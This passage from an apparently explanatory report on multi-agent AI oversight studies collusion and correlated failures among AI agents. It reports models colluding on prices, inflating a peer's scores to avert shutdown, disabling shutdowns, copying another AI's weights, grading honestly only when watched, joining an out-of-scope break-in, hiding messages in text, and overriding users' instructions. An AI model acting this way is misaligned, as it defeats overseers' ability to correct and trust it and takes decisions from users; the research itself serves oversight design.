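The same records could support a better test of the cascade. For each agent, researchers could list what it had read before joining, then compare agents that had seen only the discovery with agents that had also seen many others taking part. The result would still be inconclusive, because agents that read more of the board may have been keener to begin with. An experiment could instead give copies of an agent the same messages with and without signs that others had joined. The investigators could not do this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted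 access to it.

An overseer could have seen that something was wrong without knowing the cause. On the follow-up's timeline, a monitor counting the agents in the attack would have had about ten hours to detect the climb. The first message on the board came 65 hours before the climb ended, and any message between agents that were supposed to be isolated was reason enough to investigate.

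## From shared norms to collusion against overseers

Suppose a coding team's reviewers have spent a month approving reports that leave out test failures. They may be protecting one another, which would be collusion, or they may all have missed the same failures. The overseer sees the same approvals either way.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of someone entitled to have them act independently. Buyers are entitled to sellers that compete, and an overseer is entitled to reviewers that judge each report on its merits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that collusion usually involves secrecy and often breaks a law or rule. Neither matters much to an overseer, because reviewers that trade approvals are no more useful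 when they do it openly.

Economists call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes a case of explicit collusion in which sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and programmed their software to keep to the agreement. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high because it expects that if it cuts its price, the others will cut theirs. Unlike explicit collusion, adapting to other companies' prices without any contact generally does not break competition law.

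This line is harder to draw for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that a common cause can link two agents' decisions just as messages can, and shared training is an obvious candidate. A similar problem arises when companies use the same pricing algorithm, and the OECD reports that authorities then ask what the companies knew. In one European case, the court held that companies aware of a shared system's pricing practice could be presumed to have taken part in it unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or had other evidence to the contrary. Overseers often cannot tell what an AI agent knows, so they have to rely more on how its behaviour changes with the circumstances.

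| Reason for the agreement | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Reviewers on one model all prefer short reports | They still do when each works alone |
| Correlated error | Reviewers all overlook the same failure | They overlook it even when finding it would earn them credit |
| Legitimate teamwork | Reviewers divide the tests among themselves | An overseer who knew about it would want it to continue |
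| Collusion | Reviewers pass one another's reports so that nobody fails | It stops when they have nothing to gain from it |

Agreement that harms the agents themselves is unlikely to be collusion. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores.

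### Sellers that stop competing

The clearest experiments on collusion concern prices. In August 2026, Anthropic described a game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Conventional learning algorithms usually settle near that price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran 28 pairings of such algorithms for ten million rounds, and 25 finished in the competitive range.

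When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

Self-interest is enough to sustain such prices. Suppose three sellers buy at 10, all sell at 14, and share 24 buyers equally in each round. Each earns 32 per round. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 gets all the buyers and earns almost 96, but if the others then sell at cost for good, it earns nothing afterwards. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, keeping to the shared price is worth 32/(1 − δ) on average. This is more than 96 if δ is above two thirds. With n sellers, the condition is

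δ > 1 − 1/n,

or 87.5% for eight sellers. No seller in this calculation cares what the others think of it.

Anthropic's result is better evidence of shared interest than of approval-seeking, because the agents kept their prices aligned without any channel for praise or complaint, and the reason quoted above is about profit. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They told pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over either a long or a short period. Prices settled about 22% above the competitive level with the long period and close to it with the short one. Any wish for the other seller's approval should have been much the same in both cases.

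Convergence could explain some of the penny-matching, since copies of one model with the same costs may choose the same price anyway. What agents see also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could sustain high prices when they set a price every round after reading the full history of their own and rivals' prices. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show that seeing rivals' prices was decisive. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

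*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents reached high prices without being told to collude, and small changes to the prompt substantially changed how high those prices were. Simpler software seems to have had a similar effect in real markets. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite.

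### From approval to weaker oversight

Sellers gain directly from high prices, but a reviewer may gain nothing by passing a bad report. The concern that it will do so anyway rests on a different argument:

1. AI agents respond to one another's approval.
2. A group of agents can come to approve of something its overseers forbid.
3. Agents that are open to the same approval do part of the overseeing.
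4. Peer approval can therefore weaken oversight without any agent planning it.

Some evidence counts against the first premise. Upvotes on Moltbook had no detectable effect on what agents wrote, and agents in some experiments may have copied a method simply because it worked. But Vaid's agents cheated less after an audit reversed the acceptance of a cheat, even though they could still see the cheat, so approval had an effect beyond that of the example alone. The premise does not hold equally for every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat.

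One objection to the second premise is that most of this approval came from automatic checks, not from agents. When agents in the DeepMind swarm noticed cheating, more of them protested than joined in. Agents' own leanings can also be strong enough to keep a group from drifting. However, the premise requires only that some groups come to approve of forbidden behaviour. Agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack praised and helped with a break-in that many of them knew was out of scope. Most of them had found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so this case shows that the second premise can be true but not how often it is.

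The third premise is the easiest for an overseer to make false, because a reviewer doesn't need to read the team's chat, know whose work it is judging or have a stake in the result. In practice, many reviewers do know these things, and one study suggests that this knowledge can change their verdicts.

### Managers that protect other AIs

In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study of what they call peer preservation. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that they put seven models to work at a fictional company. Each model had to assess another AI or manage the server that held the other AI's files, and doing the job faithfully would get the other AI shut down. The prompts never asked the models to prevent this. In one scenario, the model acting as manager marked 20 of the other AI's answers, which the researchers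 had chosen so that an honest score would fall below the shutdown threshold.

All seven models protected the other AI at significant rates. Some raised its scores above the threshold, while others interfered with the shutdown or moved its files to safety. The highest rates that Kahn reports are for these more drastic actions:

| Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials |
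| Gemini 3 Pro | Copied the other AI's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Openly refused to take part, calling the shutdown "unethical" |

The other four models were GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Some models also graded honestly when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments on five of the seven models and mostly confirmed the direction of the results but not their size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the 99.7% figure may no longer describe that model.

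Researchers disagree about what the behaviour means. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who expects models trained on human text to be protective because people are. Other critics think the models may have recognised that they were being tested, or object to describing them in human terms at all. Yujin Potter, one of the study's authors, replied that the name describes an outcome, not a motive. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know the cause. The study's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

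Google DeepMind had earlier found that models' attempts to save themselves almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the importance of their goals. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such language. But in the scenarios, the team did give the manager a record of its relationship with the other AI, which in some versions included a trust score out of ten, and told it that a poor result meant shutdown. A model could easily read this as a story about loyalty.

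The replication's most informative test replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested protected the human about as often as they protected the AI, with no significant difference. This counts against a special loyalty among AIs and fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague. The rates could still differ, because comparing 50 runs with 50 others would usually miss a true difference of ten percentage points.

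For the third premise, the motive matters less than the fact that an AI reviewer's verdict can depend on which AI it is reviewing and what will happen to that AI. Models protected trusted colleagues more strongly, but they also protected AIs they had worked badly with. Collusion would require, for example, two reviewers that each pass the other's work because they expect the same treatment. Here the AI under review did nothing in return and may not have known about the favour. The behaviour also isn't evidence of approval-seeking, since nobody was there to thank the manager.

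### Failing together without a plan

Oversight can weaken without such a bargain, even when no reviewer intends to let a failure through. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a hidden failure. If they work separately, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. Now suppose the second and third can see earlier verdicts, and that they go along with an approval 80% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Each then has only a 10% chance of objecting after the first has approved, and the team catches about 60% of hidden failures (1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9).

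Seeking approval from other agents can strengthen oversight as well as weaken it. Reviewers that expect criticism for missing a failure may look harder, and a first reviewer that objects can draw attention to a problem the others would have missed. When approval-seeking does weaken oversight, the failure need not be planned. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, considers unplanned failures of this kind less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks AI companies underestimate them. These failures matter when judging evidence of safety. A company may have good evidence that its models don't pursue secret goals from one task to the next, but this would not rule out many agents going wrong together because of something they had all just read.

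### What makes reviewers independent

The obvious remedy is to add more reviewers, but its value depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much evidence as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand reviewers are worth no more than five independent ones.

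Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations by having AI judges pick the better of two answers. Their main panel of ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5 independent judges. They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
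|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent, but the three leading models were still slightly more accurate on these questions. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71% against 68% for the three leading models. An overseer therefore has to measure accuracy as well as independence, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples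 for this.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation may be unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong.

These studies measure shared mistakes, not how susceptible models are to approval. Using reviewers from different companies may still reduce the favouritism that AI judges show toward their own model family. But because mistakes are correlated across companies, coming from a different company is weak evidence that a reviewer is independent.

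Giving reviewers different evidence may help more. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested rules for approving payments. A rule requiring approval from reviewers with at least two separate sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. In a coding team, one reviewer could read the report, another could run the tests, and a third could examine the changed code. A misleading report would then affect only the first reviewer.

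The peer-preservation results suggest another precaution, which is not to tell a reviewer whose work it is judging or what a low score will lead to. This should remove the extra protection that reviewers give trusted colleagues, though nobody has shown that it would remove all of it. The reviewer would also lose useful context, such as the mistakes a particular agent tends to make.

### Differences that disrupt collusion

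Differences between agents can also make deliberate cooperation harder. Keppo and colleagues varied their pairs of sellers one feature at a time, starting from the two long-term sellers whose prices were 22% above the competitive level:

| Change | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| One seller maximises short-term profit | 10% |
| One seller has less access to market data | 7% |
| A conventional learning algorithm replaces one seller | 2–8% |
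| A smaller version of the model replaces one seller | 21% |

Using models of different sizes did almost nothing to reduce collusion, because the larger model led on prices and the smaller one followed. Prices rose to 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, then fell to 11% above it with four and 3% with five. Anthropic found collusion in games with up to eight sellers, some of which had private messages, so adding agents does not reliably prevent collusion.

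Differences between agents also disrupt cooperation that people want. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which tell drivers to move to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Differences are therefore more useful between a team and its reviewers than within the team.

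### Watching the channels

People can also read what agents write to one another. This would have exposed the explicit price floors in Anthropic's game, but not the penny-matching, which needed no messages. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary text, so a conversation that looks innocent may still contain hidden messages.

Telling agents that they are being watched does not replace monitoring them. *Position* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents in markets, found that such a warning had little effect on what agents wrote in their reasoning. In one case, agents whose prompt hinted at collusion colluded more after the warning, but their reasoning did not look noticeably more or less suspicious. Song recommends monitoring models' reasoning, which revealed strategies for protecting other AIs in her team's study. The result from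 *Position* suggests that monitors should also compare the reasoning with what the agents do.

Anderson also warns that if developers train agents against another AI's verdicts while the bad behaviour still earns a high reward, the agents have an incentive to hide it better or to collude with the grader. Keeping some checks out of training reduces this pressure, but developers then lose an easy way to correct the problems those checks find.

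Monitoring and complaints also need a person who will act on them, as the unread protests in the DeepMind swarm showed. This takes up time that AI reviewers were supposed to save. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals were easier to deal with than secretly inflated scores, because an overseer could see the disagreement, consider the objection and give the job to someone else. An agent that is allowed to refuse openly has less reason to falsify a review, but an overseer who always accepts refusals is letting the agent decide.

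### What isolation would cost

Stopping agents from communicating at all would be the most thorough way to prevent collusion, but teams would lose a lot. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and had them search 15 software projects for security flaws and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort. The two groups were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both were told to search. But they found only 12 of the same flaws, so either method alone would have missed many.

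Communication can also end conflicts. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents that didn't know about one another were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Many sabotaged one another's work. Some eventually worked out that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

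Some of those truces came close to collusion. In several runs, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions in favour of the winner's. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The contests ended the sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users. An overseer could keep most of the benefit by letting agents negotiate a truce and propose a solution, while leaving the choice of language to the users.
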